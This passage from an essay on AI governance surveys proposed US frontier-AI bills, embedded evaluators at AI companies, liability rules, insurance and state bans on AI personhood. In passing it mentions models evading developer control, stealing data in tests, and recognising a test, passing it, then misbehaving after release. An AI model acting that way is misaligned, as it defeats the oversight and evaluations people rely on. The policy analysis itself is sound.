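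The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), also borrows from criminal law to describe what machines might do. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual did it. It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This comes close to Gervais and Nay's idea of treating machine conduct as intentional, but the definition only identifies risks that the developer must manage, so nobody would have to prove the model's intent or prosecute it.

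Trahan has since revised the bill, and by early December 2026 Congress had two major alternatives. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, as Targeted News Service records. None of the three is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the main differences:

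| Bill | Who tests the models | What the developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government, for internal use as well as public release |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system, with approval needed before each release |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation system without binding federal safety standards |

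SAFE AI would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

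These bills apply whether or not the machine has interests. An examiner can fail a model for stealing data in a test, whatever the cause. The bills affect people more directly, because a company whose model fails loses sales until it fixes the problem.

Testing depends on the examiners' capacity, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement in a similar plan would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than those run by a new industry of private assessors. A model that recognised it was being tested could still pass and then misbehave, which is a reason to keep monitoring it after release.

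Delay is a particular problem for SAFE AI, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, though the emergency power would start almost at once.

Lawmakers have also changed their minds about overriding state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state rules on catastrophic risk, and so would a Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft paired the override with a duty of care for AI companies. None of the three current bills would displace stronger state laws. Companies dislike following several sets of rules, but states could still act if a federal standard turned out to be weak.

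The companies are also trying to influence the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have already given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators report. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which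 named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors study models, and their unusual access means they also monitor people. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't normally see whether managers ignored a warning or cut a test short to meet a deadline. Holmström's theory was designed for this kind of hidden action. The arrangement therefore treats the developer as the agent, as Yoo and Giannetti do, and the public roughly as the principal.

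The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank has no choice about its examiners. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and many other organisations called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but one limited to what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wants the law to require independent monitors at every such company. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

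Who hires an auditor can affect how truthfully the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some readings checked again. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. AI assessors care about their reputations and may resist such pressure better, but those who want to be invited back still have a reason to soften their findings. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the original FRONTIER Act dealt with part of this problem by having the Government Accountability Office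 check auditors' independence every year.

### Provider liability

Tests and assessors are meant to prevent harm, and liability rules decide who pays for harm they fail to prevent. Kolt would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm and has the resources to repair it. This avoids a problem Matthew Oliver identified in agency law, where a principal's liability depends on control over the agent. If the same rule applied to machines, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI less.

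Agency law expects more from an agent with special skills, so a court might hold an AI agent built for medicine to a higher standard of care than a general-purpose one that answers the same question. That seems fair, but Kolt also warns that it could lead rich companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with fewer resources for safety.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026 onwards. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. When the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if one is likely. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for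 the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Matthias directly, at least on compensation.

In Europe, then, the cyclist whom the delivery software hit would have a claim against the software's maker that no contract could take away. The restaurant with the overpriced oven would get nothing, because the directive protects individuals and does not cover purely financial loss. The cyclist could still lose, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody yet knows how much safety that is for software that drives better than most people but still hits someone.

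In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover some of the remaining cases. The directive would have made it easier for people suing a careless provider or user to obtain evidence and to establish that the carelessness led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Someone who loses a job because a company used a screening tool carelessly must therefore rely on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

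California has taken a narrower step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This puts the instrumental view into statute. The law creates no new liability, however, and leaves other defences available. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did, and in many cases that argument will rest on the same evidence as the one the law bars.

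SAFE AI seems to go further. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would be in much the same position as an employer whose driver hits someone, except that no one would have to decide whether the software had been negligent. The cyclist would benefit if the delivery software ran on a covered model, but the restaurant probably would not, because it is the developer's customer and not a third party.

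A developer could fairly object that it might have to pay for a deployer's mistake. Suppose a delivery company switches off the driving software's speed limit and the vehicle then hits someone. The driving is the model's unintended act, but the company could have prevented the accident at no cost. If the developer could not recover the money from the company, the rule would protect the party that Kolt's test would hold liable. The bill would therefore need a provision for sharing the loss. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan had proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

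### Compulsory insurance

Holding a developer liable does little for a victim if the developer has no money. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this problem for self-driving cars. When an insured car that officially counts as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to show that the software drove worse than a person would. The Act leaves open what the machine is, and it moves the dispute over fault to two companies that can afford it.

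In 2020 the European Parliament asked for something similar for all high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and payments of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left compulsory insurance for a later review in its 2022 proposal, which it later withdrew.

Cars suit this approach because insurers have a century of accident records. They have no comparable records for an agent that negotiates contracts, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, few companies might be willing to sell it, and the requirement would then effectively ban small developers.

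### Laws against machine personhood

A few American states have ruled out the last of the four views, at least in part. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. All three also deny it to animals and features of the natural environment, so legislators evidently weren't concerned only with AI. The laws prevent a company from claiming that its model is a separate person responsible for its own acts, so legal claims remain against humans and their firms.

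The state bans on machine personhood may restrict less than they appear to. O'Keefe and colleagues want to give machines duties without rights, and it is unclear whether the bans would forbid that. The bans also would not obviously stop the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, because the legal person there is the company, and companies are already persons in all three states. An owner could therefore obey the ban and still limit her liability by putting her software in a company with few assets.
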